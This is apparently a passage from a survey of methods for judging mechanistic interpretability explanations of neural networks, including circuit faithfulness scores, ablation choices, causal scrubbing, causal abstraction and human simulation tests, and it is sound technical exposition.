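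Wang and colleagues also ran a test without ablation. If the network finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. They added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object again, and the wrong name then had the higher logit 23 per cent of the time, against 0.7 per cent normally. When the added sentence mentioned the subject instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This supports the claimed algorithm more directly than an ablation score does, though they acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

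### One circuit, many scores

A gap of 0.46 means little unless the reader knows the scale, so later researchers often report a ratio of the same form as the activation patching score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define faithfulness as

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m is the task measure, such as the logit difference, N is the full network, and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the network with every component ablated. A circuit that does no better than the empty one scores 0, and one that matches the full network scores 1.

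Suppose that the full network's logit difference is 3.0. With mean ablation, the empty circuit gives 0.5 and the circuit under test gives 2.5:

$$f=\frac{2.5-0.5}{3.0-0.5}=0.8$$

Now the researcher takes the replacement activations from sentences whose answer is the other name. These push the output towards the wrong name, so the empty circuit gives −1.0 and the circuit gives 0.5:

$$f=\frac{0.5-(-1.0)}{3.0-(-1.0)}=0.375$$

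Although the network and the circuit are the same in both cases, a researcher would probably publish the first score but continue working on the circuit after getting the second.

The ratio can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70m, a small model, and 0.07 for one in Gemma, a larger model from Google. A score of 3.48 is no better than a score of 1, because it means the circuit favours one answer far more strongly than the network does. This can happen when the circuit leaves out components that oppose that answer.

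Miller and colleagues studied how much such scores depend on the experimenter. They list six choices:

- how finely to divide the network;
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections (edges) or entire paths;
- what to replace the activations with;
- at which positions in the text to do it;
- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one;
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything else.

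Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations.

The IOI circuit's score ranged from below 0 to above 100 per cent depending on these choices. Ablating edges gave substantially higher scores than ablating whole heads. Replacing activations with those from individual corrupted sentences gave lower scores than using averages over many such sentences. Ablating at every position also gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions the circuit leaves out. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, but tested it by ablating heads and reported a score of 87 per cent. When Miller and colleagues tested it at the level of edges and positions, the median score was well over 100 per cent.

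Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80 per cent. Calculating each sentence's percentage first gives 50 and 200, which average 125 per cent. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of difference for the IOI circuit. They also found that scores varied greatly between sentences, with some outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual inputs, so a good average partly reflects overshoots and undershoots that cancel out.

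The pattern was similar for two other circuits. One, in a four-layer model, predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, it did much better with average activations than with corrupted ones. The other circuit recalls which of three sports a famous player plays. Its accuracy fell to zero with corrupted activations, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Those activations came from players of other sports, so they pushed the network towards a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues add that this doesn't refute the circuit's discoverers, who only wanted to locate where the network recalls the fact.

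One possible defence is that different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues support this with tiny networks compiled from a written program instead of trained, so that the correct circuit is known. In one of them, an edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the edge. Replacing the activation with its value on another input preserves the information, so the circuit doesn't need the edge. An earlier study had judged three automatic methods for finding circuits against the correct circuit under zero ablation, and all three had fallen short. When Miller and colleagues used the correct circuit for the kind of ablation the methods themselves use, all three recovered it perfectly.

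There is no best circuit for a set of prompts until a researcher chooses an ablation. Zero ablation suits someone who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever determines that a name comes next, and mean ablation suits someone who takes that as given. It is reasonable for the circuit to depend on the researcher's question, but the order of averaging and the number of sentences used to compute the mean activation don't correspond to any question about the network. The score also rose as the number of sentences grew. Researchers who make these choices after seeing the results can pick whichever give the highest score.

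### Testing circuits against a null hypothesis

It is also unclear whether a score of 87 per cent is good. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replaced the score with statistical tests. Each test has a null hypothesis, an assumption that the researcher keeps unless the data count strongly against it.

They tested six published circuits, two from compiled networks and four from trained ones. The latter four were the induction, IOI and Python documentation circuits, and a "greater-than" circuit that completes "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year.

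| Test | Null hypothesis | Result that counts as a pass | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full network on 40 to 60 per cent of inputs | Null kept | Both compiled |
| Independence | Once the circuit is ablated, the network's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | Null kept | Both compiled, induction |
| Minimality | Removing an edge matters more than removing a random added edge, over 90 per cent of the time | Null kept for every edge | Both compiled, induction, documentation |
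| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90 per cent of random circuits | Null rejected | All four trained, up to some size of random circuit |
| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random circuit at most 90 per cent of the time | Null rejected | All four trained, against random circuits from outside the circuit |

The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three strict tests. In the minimality test, about 20 per cent of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the greater-than circuit's could be removed with little or no loss of faithfulness. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head in the IOI circuit mattered, because a head can matter even if some of its connections do not.

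These failures are more informative than the passes, because a circuit passes the strict tests when the data show no fault, and with too few prompts almost any circuit would pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault. The equivalence test also counts only how often the circuit outscores the network, not by how much, so a circuit that scores far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the other half would pass.

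The sufficiency and partial necessity tests put the burden of proof on the circuit, but how hard they are to pass depends on the random circuits used for comparison. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the network's edges. This is not very surprising, because a random circuit missing a tenth of the edges will usually lack some that the behaviour needs. The induction and documentation circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30 per cent of the edges.

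When Shi and colleagues tested partial necessity by replacing activations with ones from corrupted inputs, ablating the entire network did less damage than ablating only the IOI or greater-than circuit. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from ablating a circuit is not enough to establish its quality, which seems right, since destroying all of a mechanism should do at least as much damage as destroying part of it.

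### Scoring the methods that find circuits

Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares circuit-finding methods rather than individual circuits. Its four tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and school science questions. It tests the methods on four language models with up to 8 billion parameters, plus a small one that the researchers trained to contain a known IOI circuit.

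The benchmark takes size into account directly. Each method has to produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's edges to all of them, which gives a curve of faithfulness f against the proportion of edges k. Two scores summarise the curve:

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 \lvert 1-f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when a circuit includes components that help with the task, so an f above 1 raises it. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit departs from the full network in either direction, and is best at 0. Earlier researchers used "faithfulness" for both purposes, sometimes within the same study. CMD is the better measure for explaining how a network produces a behaviour, because a circuit that leaves out the opposing heads misrepresents the network even if it performs the task well.

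Random circuits had CMD scores between 0.68 and 0.75. The best method on average, a variant of edge attribution patching, scored between 0.00 and 0.22. It estimates the effect of patching each edge from gradients averaged along a path between two inputs, as in integrated gradients. Patching each edge individually should be more accurate, but its scores were erratic, at 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.49 for the same task in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, because the method is slow. They also point out that measuring edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many are patched at once, as the backup heads showed.

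The results also support Miller and colleagues on the choice of ablation. Methods did best when they searched with the same kind of ablation that the benchmark uses for scoring. For IOI in GPT-2 small, plain edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 with the matching ablation and 0.29 with mean ablation. On the network with the known circuit, where researchers can check the edges directly, mean ablation was slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but it suggests that part of a good score comes from using the same ablation for searching and scoring.

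The benchmark still penalises large circuits only lightly. Circuits with more than a tenth of the edges account for nine-tenths of the area in both formulas. Suppose one method reaches full faithfulness with 1 per cent of the edges and another needs 10 per cent, and both curves rise in a straight line and then stay at 1. Their CMD scores are 0.005 and 0.05, which look almost equal next to the 0.7 of a random circuit. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 edges at this level of detail, so the first circuit has about 320 edges, which is already hard to read, and the second has about 3,200, which is too many for anyone to understand.

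Another way to get smaller circuits is to train networks in which most weights are zero. Barez and colleagues class this weight-sparse training as interpretability by design. A small circuit in such a network is easier to read, but its size isn't evidence that it is faithful or complete. It also explains the sparse network rather than the ordinary networks people use.

A second track of the benchmark concerns single variables, such as the carried 1 in addition, and scores alignment maps by interchange intervention accuracy. Maps trained for the variable in question did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, were no better than individual neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a community competition built on the benchmark, in which non-linear methods produced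 large improvements on this track. Given the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, higher accuracy from a more flexible map should not count as a better explanation without careful controls.

### Reporting several checks together

By 2026, some researchers had stopped relying on a single number. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a software library that reports six checks on a circuit:

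- faithfulness when everything outside the circuit takes its activations from a corrupted input;
- faithfulness under zero ablation and mean ablation, with a separate score for each;
- stability, the overlap between circuits found from different samples of the same data;
- robustness to rewording and to other ways of corrupting the prompts;
- a comparison with circuits of the same size, consisting of random components or those with the largest weights;
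- transfer to a related task.

The library also labels a score invalid when the clean and corrupted inputs give nearly the same result, since dividing by a number close to zero can produce almost any ratio. Reporting every ablation makes it harder to publish only the one with the best score. The transfer check tests for the failures on other data that Zhao warned about. Each check is still permissive on its own. For example, a method that always returned the whole network would be perfectly stable.

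Khadka (2026) gives an example of this kind of reporting in *MechRL*. He trained a program by trial and error to remove edges from GPT-2 small while preserving a behaviour, then applied it to seven behaviours not included in its training. After a short round of further training, the circuits had between 290 and 700 edges and faithfulness scores between 0.89 and 0.995, based on how closely their next-word probabilities matched the network's.

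Khadka also ran three controls on the circuits from before the extra training. Ablating each circuit destroyed the behaviour. For the six behaviours with a published circuit, his circuits contained all or nearly all of the heads that earlier researchers had named. Random circuits of the same size scored 0.00 on all seven behaviours.

Comparing a circuit with random circuits tests whether any few hundred edges would have worked as well. Beyond that it is a weak test, because 500 edges chosen at random from 32,000 are very unlikely to include the particular connections that a behaviour needs. Shi and colleagues made the test stricter by building their random circuits from complete paths between input and output and making them larger than the circuit under test.

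Beating random circuits establishes little, as a rough calculation shows. Picking out 500 particular edges from 32,000 takes about 3,700 bits. By definition, a tenth of all circuits of that size are more faithful than the other 90 per cent, so passing at that threshold provides only about 3.3 of those bits. A higher threshold helps a little, but 100 random circuits are too few to show that a circuit is much better than the top 1 per cent, which is under 7 bits. The harder comparison is with a rival circuit of the same size that was also selected for faithfulness, since several different circuits may pass at once.

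## Matching an algorithm: causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Wang and colleagues assigned a function to each group of heads in their circuit, such as detecting the repeated name or copying the remaining one. Their faithfulness score of 87 per cent doesn't test whether those functions are correct, because swapping the labels on the duplicate token heads and the name mover heads would leave the circuit's components and its score unchanged.

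A stricter view is that an explanation must name the algorithm a network follows and say which internal states carry its variables. Such an explanation implies which states researchers can swap between inputs without changing the output. Suppose an activation matters only because it records whether the first number in the input is above 3. If two inputs both have a first number above 3, replacing the activation's value on one with its value on the other should not affect the output. Researchers who use causal scrubbing make many swaps of this kind. Those who use causal abstraction usually make swaps that should change the output, and check that it changes to what the algorithm predicts.

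### Two graphs and a correspondence

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from an AI safety organisation in California, introduced a procedure that derives the swaps mechanically from the hypothesis, so that researchers don't have to design a new ablation for each claim. A hypothesis has three parts:

- a graph G of the network, in which each node is a calculation and each edge passes one calculation's result to another;
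- a graph I of the proposed algorithm, drawn in the same way;
- a correspondence c, which matches every node of I to a different node of G.

If two nodes are connected in I, the matching nodes must be connected in G. Nodes of G with no partner in I are unimportant according to the hypothesis. A researcher may redraw G, for example by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as the new graph gives the same output on every input in the dataset.

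The correspondence specifies which nodes match, but not how to translate an activation into a value of the algorithm's variable, so the test needs no decoder. It only checks whether inputs that are equivalent according to I are also interchangeable in G. Redwood Research acknowledge that this is weaker than showing that the activation represents the variable.

Their example is a network that receives three numbers and predicts a yes-or-no label. According to the hypothesis, node A checks whether the first number is above 3, node B checks whether the second is, and node D combines them with "or". Node C also feeds into D but is unimportant. One scrubbed run might go like this:

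1. Draw a reference input from the dataset, say (5, 6, 7) with the label "yes". The final output will be scored against this label.
2. At least one of the first two numbers is above 3, so D should be "true". Choose a random input for which that also holds, say (8, 0, 4).
3. On (8, 0, 4), A should be "true" and B "false". Choose a separate random input for each that gives the same answer, say (4, 1, 9) for A and (7, 2, 5) for B.
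4. A should use only the first number, so give it the 4 from (4, 1, 9) and take the other two numbers from a random input. Do the same for B with the 2.
5. Run C on another random input.
6. Compute D from these activations of A, B and C, and the output from D.

The procedure works recursively backwards from the output, choosing new inputs at every node in I. The network ends up processing parts of many different inputs. If the hypothesis is true, it should still behave as it does on the reference input. Researchers repeat this for many reference inputs and average the loss, a measure of the network's error.

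Causal scrubbing replaces unimportant activations with activations from random real inputs, instead of setting them to zero or to an average. Redwood Research argue that this better matches what people mean when they call a component unimportant. They usually mean that it carries no relevant information about this particular input, not that the network would work without it. Activations from a random input stay in their usual range but lose their connection to the right answer.

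### Loss recovered

To put the result on a scale, the researchers compare it with two other losses:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{E_{\text{scrubbed}}-E_{\text{random}}}{E_{\text{model}}-E_{\text{random}}}\times 100\%$$

Here E_scrubbed is the average loss after scrubbing, E_model is the loss of the unmodified network, and E_random is the loss when the network's outputs are shuffled among the inputs. A hypothesis that preserves the network's average performance scores 100 per cent. The score can fall below zero or exceed 100 per cent.

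The small XOR network, which outputs h₁ − 2h₂, shows what the test can detect. Anything above one half again counts as 1. Suppose a researcher wrongly claims that h₁ carries "a without b" and h₂ carries "b without a". On the input (1, 0), "b without a" is false, so the procedure may replace h₂ with its value on (0, 0), (1, 0) or (1, 1). The last of these sets h₂ to 1, and the output becomes −1 instead of 1. Taking the loss to be the share of wrong answers gives these scores:

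| Hypothesis about the XOR network | Right answers after scrubbing | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| "At least one, but not both", in steps | 100% | 100% |
| "a without b, or b without a", in steps | 61% | 22% |
| "XOR", as a single step | 100% | 100% |
| Output unrelated to input | 50% | 0% |

The test rejects an algorithm that gives the right output on every input, which comparing outputs alone could not do. But it also gives a perfect score to a hypothesis that doesn't describe how the network computes XOR.

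### Brackets and induction

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues applied the method to a three-layer transformer that judges whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and no bracket closes before it has opened. Based on earlier work, the researchers believed that two attention heads check the first condition and a third checks the second.

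| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the untouched network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Two heads check the count, one checks the nesting | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The count heads also check that the first bracket is open | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, plus how the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| First-bracket version, plus how the nesting head gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
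| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

More detailed hypotheses scored lower because they permit more swaps, each of which can expose a mistake. Testing the full hypothesis combines up to 51 different inputs in a single run. The simpler hypothesis was wrong about what the count heads check, but nobody would have suspected this from its score of 88 per cent, and the improved version scored only 93. Most strings that pass the count also start with the right bracket, so the two properties are strongly correlated and confusing them lowers the score only slightly.

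A comparison that the researchers added later makes the 72 per cent less impressive. About 26 per cent of the strings are balanced, so a predictor that always gives a 26 per cent chance of "balanced" has a loss of 0.573, less than half the full hypothesis's 1.22. This constant guess would score about 87 per cent on the same scale. Shuffling is a very weak baseline because the network is so confident that its answers incur enormous losses when they are assigned to the wrong strings.

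The researchers admitted that they should have included this comparison but still thought the result meaningful, because scrubbing preserves the network's confidence, and confident mistakes produce a high loss. The accuracy figures partly support them. Always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74 per cent of the time, while the scrubbed network is right 82 per cent of the time. So the hypothesis captures something real, but "72 per cent recovered" doesn't mean it accounts for 72 per cent of the mechanism.

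They also studied induction, where a network completes the A-B-A pattern. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then copies a value from wherever they match. The initial hypothesis was the textbook one, that queries and values come directly from the word at their position, while heads in the layer below supply keys that carry the previous word. It recovered only 35 per cent of the loss in a two-layer network without MLPs.

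The researchers raised the score to 86 per cent by changing the hypothesis in three ways. They let the head match three consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) instead of one, let queries and values also use what the lower layer computes about the current position, and treated separately three lower heads that respond to repetitions of the current token. The test used real web text, chosen so that induction would often but not always help. The hypothesis therefore also had to cover when the network relies on induction. Even so, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* acknowledges that the final hypotheses were neither fully specific nor fully understandable to humans.

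An induction circuit passed four of the five tests that Shi and colleagues ran, but those tests concerned which connections matter, not what information they carry. The 35 per cent figure suggests that researchers can find roughly the right components and still have a poor account of what those components compute.

### Low scores and the strictness of the test

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that the main contribution of causal scrubbing was its negative results. He thought explanations look bad under the method because they are bad, and that nobody has yet produced a very faithful explanation of anything beyond a toy network. Partly because of these results, his team abandoned interpretability research a few months later. Another researcher replied that the method had worked reasonably well on many small networks, including some that do modular addition.

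Some of the strictness seems excessive. The nesting head classifies a sequence as "unbalanced" if its input from any position indicates a fault. Testing these inputs one position at a time means drawing up to 40 of them separately, and one misleading activation can make the run go wrong. If each of 40 inputs had an independent 1 per cent chance of being misleading, about a third of the runs would go wrong, even though the hypothesis would be almost right about every position.

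The procedure swaps activations only between inputs with exactly the same value for a variable, yet researchers accept hypotheses with imperfect scores. Redwood Research also acknowledge this inconsistency. Allowing swaps between nearly equal values would make more sense for a continuous quantity, such as the proportion of open brackets. Sometimes the dataset contains no second input with the required property, so the procedure cannot make a meaningful swap.

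### When a false hypothesis passes

Scheurer and colleagues (*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, 2023) applied causal scrubbing to small programs whose workings they knew, to find out when it accepts false hypotheses. Causal scrubbing did well on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order. They tested hypotheses with all 24 possible orders, and a hypothesis scored worse the more intermediate sums it got wrong.

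They then tested a hypothesis about a program that compares two digits. The hypothesis treated the entire calculation as one step and used a different formula from the program's, but one that gives the same answers throughout the test data. It got a perfect scrubbed loss of 0, against 0.49 for random labels. For the same reason, the test accepts "this part sorts a list" whatever sorting method the network uses. Someone with a particular method in mind can easily take the pass as support for that method.

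A more specific hypothesis would expose the error, as in the XOR example, where splitting the wrong recipe into steps reduced its score to 22 per cent. Even then, the test does not check what happens inside each step. It also compares two formulas only on the inputs in the dataset, and they may disagree on others. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that an interpretation is only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it.

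A hypothesis can also pass when it is wrong about the outputs themselves. In another of their tests, the task is to compute XOR, but the network simply returns the first bit. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second. Scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit and replaces the first at random:

| Input | Correct answer | Network's error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
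| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Average | | ½ | ½ |

The network's measured loss was 0.50 before scrubbing and 0.51 after, a difference probably due to sampling. Scrubbing makes the network worse on some inputs and better on others, and the changes offset each other in the average. Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation, and they count the result as 100 per cent of the loss recovered. Strictly speaking, the percentage is undefined, because random labels also give a loss of 0.50 and the formula divides zero by zero.

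Their other example avoids that complication. The network adds up several numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then wrongly adds 2 to the total, so its error is 2 on every input. The false hypothesis is that the last number does not affect the output. Scrubbing replaces that number at random, which leaves the error at 2 in half the cases, reduces it to 0 in a quarter, and raises it to 4 in a quarter. The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for random labels, so the false hypothesis scores 100 per cent.

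Cancellation is more likely when the network performs badly, because there are more errors that scrubbing can correct by accident. Scheurer and colleagues advise looking at the loss on individual inputs, not just the average. In the addition example, an error that was always 2 becomes 0 or 4 on half the inputs, which is easy to see in the individual losses.

Some readers proposed going further and comparing the scrubbed network's outputs directly with the original's. Shlegeris replied that researchers often want to explain why a network does well on average, and that random interference inside it can alter individual outputs without affecting that average, so an explanation shouldn't have to account for all the noise. That is reasonable if average performance is the behaviour to be explained. But someone who says that a network returns the second bit is making a claim about its individual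 outputs, and a correct average doesn't justify that claim if those outputs are wrong.

Matching outputs would not catch every omission either. Redwood Research point out that a network may contain components that counteract a useful rule of thumb, like the two heads in the IOI circuit that lower the correct name's logit. If the test data include only cases where the rule works, those components only worsen the network's performance. Leaving them out then improves a hypothesis's score, which can offset another omission that should have lowered it.

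Swapping activations separately can also raise the score by accident. In the bracket experiments, the score for a hypothesis about the nesting head rose from 77 to 84 per cent when the researchers made the hypothesis more specific by splitting each of the head's inputs into parts and swapping the parts independently. They decided that the improvement was not legitimate, because the activations contained signs of imbalance that the hypothesis had missed, and mixing parts from different strings diluted those signs.

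### The hypothesis that everything matters

Someone can always claim that the output depends on the whole network and every detail of the input. That claim permits no swaps between different inputs, so the scrubbed network is identical to the original and recovers 100 per cent of the loss. Making it is the causal scrubbing equivalent of presenting the whole network as a circuit.

One reply is to penalise a hypothesis for its size, for example by limiting how much it may restrict the swaps. The researchers suggested something like this but had not worked out the details. Any such limit would have to penalise specificity without discouraging people from describing mechanisms that really are complicated.

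Another approach is to let an adversary add to the hypothesis, ruling out further swaps wherever this changes the score most. If the researcher has described everything relevant, the additions should make little difference. This exposes the false hypothesis in the XOR task where the network returns the first bit. The adversary adds that the first bit also matters whenever the second is 1. Inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1) then keep their original error of 1, while the other two keep their scrubbed average of ½. The changes in error no longer cancel out, so the overall loss rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

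But the adversary can only forbid swaps, and the hypothesis that everything matters already forbids all of them. Adversarial testing therefore catches hypotheses that leave something out but not those that include too much, so it also needs a size penalty. In practice, the adversary may also want to redraw the network's graph in a way that is incompatible with the researcher's version. The researchers had no general way to combine the two versions.

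Shlegeris said he regretted having presented causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses. He suggested a more modest interpretation, in which researchers use it to derive one strong prediction of a hypothesis and compare that prediction with what happens. A failed prediction counts against the hypothesis, but a false hypothesis can make a true prediction, so a pass doesn't establish much by itself. On this interpretation, the claim that everything matters passes because it predicts only that an unchanged network will behave as before, so the pass is little evidence for it. The method doesn't measure how risky a prediction was, so readers have to look at which swaps the hypothesis permitted.

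### Changing a variable on purpose

Causal scrubbing keeps each variable of the algorithm fixed and checks that the network's behaviour stays the same. An interchange intervention can instead give a variable a new value and check that the network responds as the algorithm would. The theory behind this is causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a foundation for finding algorithms that are faithful simplifications of a network. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding state in the network, once the effects are translated between the two.

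A standard example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (P) and whether the second pair matches (Q), then answers "yes" if P and Q are equal.

To test whether some part of the network's state carries P, a researcher needs two inputs:

| Run | Input | P | Q | Answer |
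|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | red, red, blue, green | true | false | no |
| Source | red, blue, green, green | false | true | no |
| Base with P from the source | | false | false | yes |

The researcher runs the network on the base input but replaces the part of its state that supposedly carries P with the value that part has on the source input. If the claim is right, the answer should change to "yes". The network answers "no" on both inputs without the intervention, so an intervention that had no effect, or one that copied the entire state, would still give "no".

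Repeating this for many pairs of inputs gives the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\Pr_{b,s}\bigl[\,N(b;\,V\!\leftarrow\! s)=A(b;\,V\!\leftarrow\! s)\,\bigr]$$

Here b is the base input, s is the source input and V is the variable. N is the network's output on b when the state aligned with V comes from s, and A is the algorithm's output on b when V has the value it takes on s. IIA scores each intervention separately as right or wrong, so errors cannot cancel out. The claim that passed causal scrubbing was that the network returns the second bit, when it actually returns the first. When the source's entire internal state replaces the base's, the network returns the source's first bit and the algorithm returns the source's second. These agree only half the time, so the claim gets an IIA of 50 per cent.

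The score still depends on which pairs of inputs the researcher uses. Suppose the chosen part of the state has no effect on the network, so the network's answer never changes. The algorithm also predicts an unchanged answer whenever P is the same in the base and the source, so this useless alignment scores 50 per cent if P is true half the time. If only one pair of objects in ten matches, P is usually false in both inputs, and the same alignment scores 82 per cent. Researchers can avoid this by reporting accuracy only for pairs where the algorithm predicts a changed answer.

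### Searching for the right directions

The researcher also has to decide which part of the state to swap. An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab calls this a clear limitation of the early work, since a researcher who tests the wrong alignments can miss a structure that is there.

Individual neurons are an easy choice but often the wrong one. Suppose a network solves hierarchical equality with P and Q coded as 1 for "match" and −1 for "no match", and stores them in two neurons as

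$$n_1=P+Q,\qquad n_2=P-Q$$

It answers "yes" when n₁ is further from zero than n₂. Each neuron contains a mixture of P and Q. If all combinations of P and Q are equally common, swapping either neuron as though it carried P gives an IIA of 50 per cent. But (n₁ + n₂)/2 equals P, and swapping that quantity while keeping (n₁ − n₂)/2, which equals Q, gives an IIA of 100 per cent.

The variables lie along axes at 45 degrees to those of the neurons. Distributed alignment search looks for such axes automatically. It leaves the network's weights fixed and trains a rotation of the activations until swaps along some of the new axes have the effects that the algorithm predicts. The researcher chooses the algorithm, the layer, and the number of axes for each variable. A rotation can separate variables that are spread over many neurons but, unlike a more flexible alignment map, it cannot compute anything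 new.

That restriction matters because, as Sutter and colleagues proved, unrestricted maps can fit any algorithm to any network under mild assumptions. Even when the maps are restricted to rotations, the search picks the best of very many candidates, so the chosen rotation's accuracy on the training pairs is biased upwards. Scoring it on new pairs corrects for this. A randomised control shows how much of the score comes from the search itself.

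### Axioms for an interpretation

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, tried to define more generally what it means for a network to match an algorithm. They borrowed from program analysis, where researchers reason about software by replacing its exact states with simpler, abstract ones. In their framework, an interpretation divides the network into successive components and pairs each with a step of the algorithm. It must also include a way to translate activations into abstract values and back.

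The main axioms set four requirements, each of which may fail on a small share of inputs:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Running the network up to some point and translating the result gives the same value as running the algorithm up to that point. |
| Component equivalence | Each component, given the network's own activations, does what its step in the algorithm says. |
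| Prefix replaceability | Replacing the network up to some point with the algorithm, translated back into activations, leaves the final output the same. |
| Component replaceability | Replacing any single component in this way leaves the final output the same. |

Equivalence alone isn't enough, because the network may not use a value that is present in its activations, or may use something else as well. The replaceability axioms address this by giving later components only what they need under the interpretation. Checking prefixes as well as single components shows whether small errors accumulate. If each of ten steps were right 95 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all ten would be right only about 60 per cent of the time.

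The new case study was a small transformer trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. The input is a list of two-term conditions, such as "x or not y", and the network must output whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Palumbo and colleagues concluded that the first layer parses the list into conditions and the second tests the possible assignments. They also applied the axioms to an existing explanation of a network that does modular addition.

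The interpretation explicitly includes the translation back into activations, so others can inspect that translation for hidden computation. But an interpretation can meet all four requirements without being simple. For example, one that used the activations themselves as its "abstract" values and the network's own calculations as its algorithm would meet them perfectly.

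## Prediction by a reader: simulation tests and labels for neurons

An interpretation can satisfy all of Palumbo and colleagues' axioms without helping anyone predict what the network will do. On another view, explanations are meant to help people predict, so an explanation is adequate if someone who has it predicts the network's behaviour better than someone who does not. Researchers call a network simulatable when a person can predict its outputs on new inputs.

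*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed two tests of this kind. In forward simulation, a person predicts the network's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what change to the input would produce a different one. In both tests the right answer depends on what the network does, even if the network is mistaken. Doshi-Velez and Kim meant these tests as cheaper substitutes for experiments on real tasks, such as diagnosis by doctors.

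### Readers with and without the explanation

A high score in a simulation test doesn't show that the explanation helped. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested people on several networks, including one that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and was right about 81 per cent of the time. Anyone who can read a review could therefore predict about 81 per cent of that network's outputs without an explanation, by judging each review correctly. An experimenter who tested only people with explanations would wrongly credit the explanations for that accuracy.

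Hase and Bansal avoided the problem by measuring people's accuracy with and without explanations, and by choosing inputs so that the network was right on only half of them. They also tested people on inputs other than the ones explained, because some explanations show the network's prediction. Participants had to answer every question, because an explanation that covers very few cases could look good if people were allowed to skip the rest.

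The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Besides the film reviews, they worked with a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Without explanations, they predicted 63 per cent of outputs for the reviews and 71 per cent for incomes. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation and found two clear improvements:

- LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, raised accuracy on the income task by 11 percentage points, give or take 9.
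- Prototypes, which show a similar known example, raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 10 points, again give or take 9.

A combination of four methods added 0.3 points on the income task. Even the two improvements are fairly weak evidence. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and about one would look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Participants also saw the same examples twice, so some of the improvement could come from practice. A control group that took the test twice without explanations would show how much.

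Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better after explanations they rated highly. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice not to use people's opinions of an explanation to measure its faithfulness.

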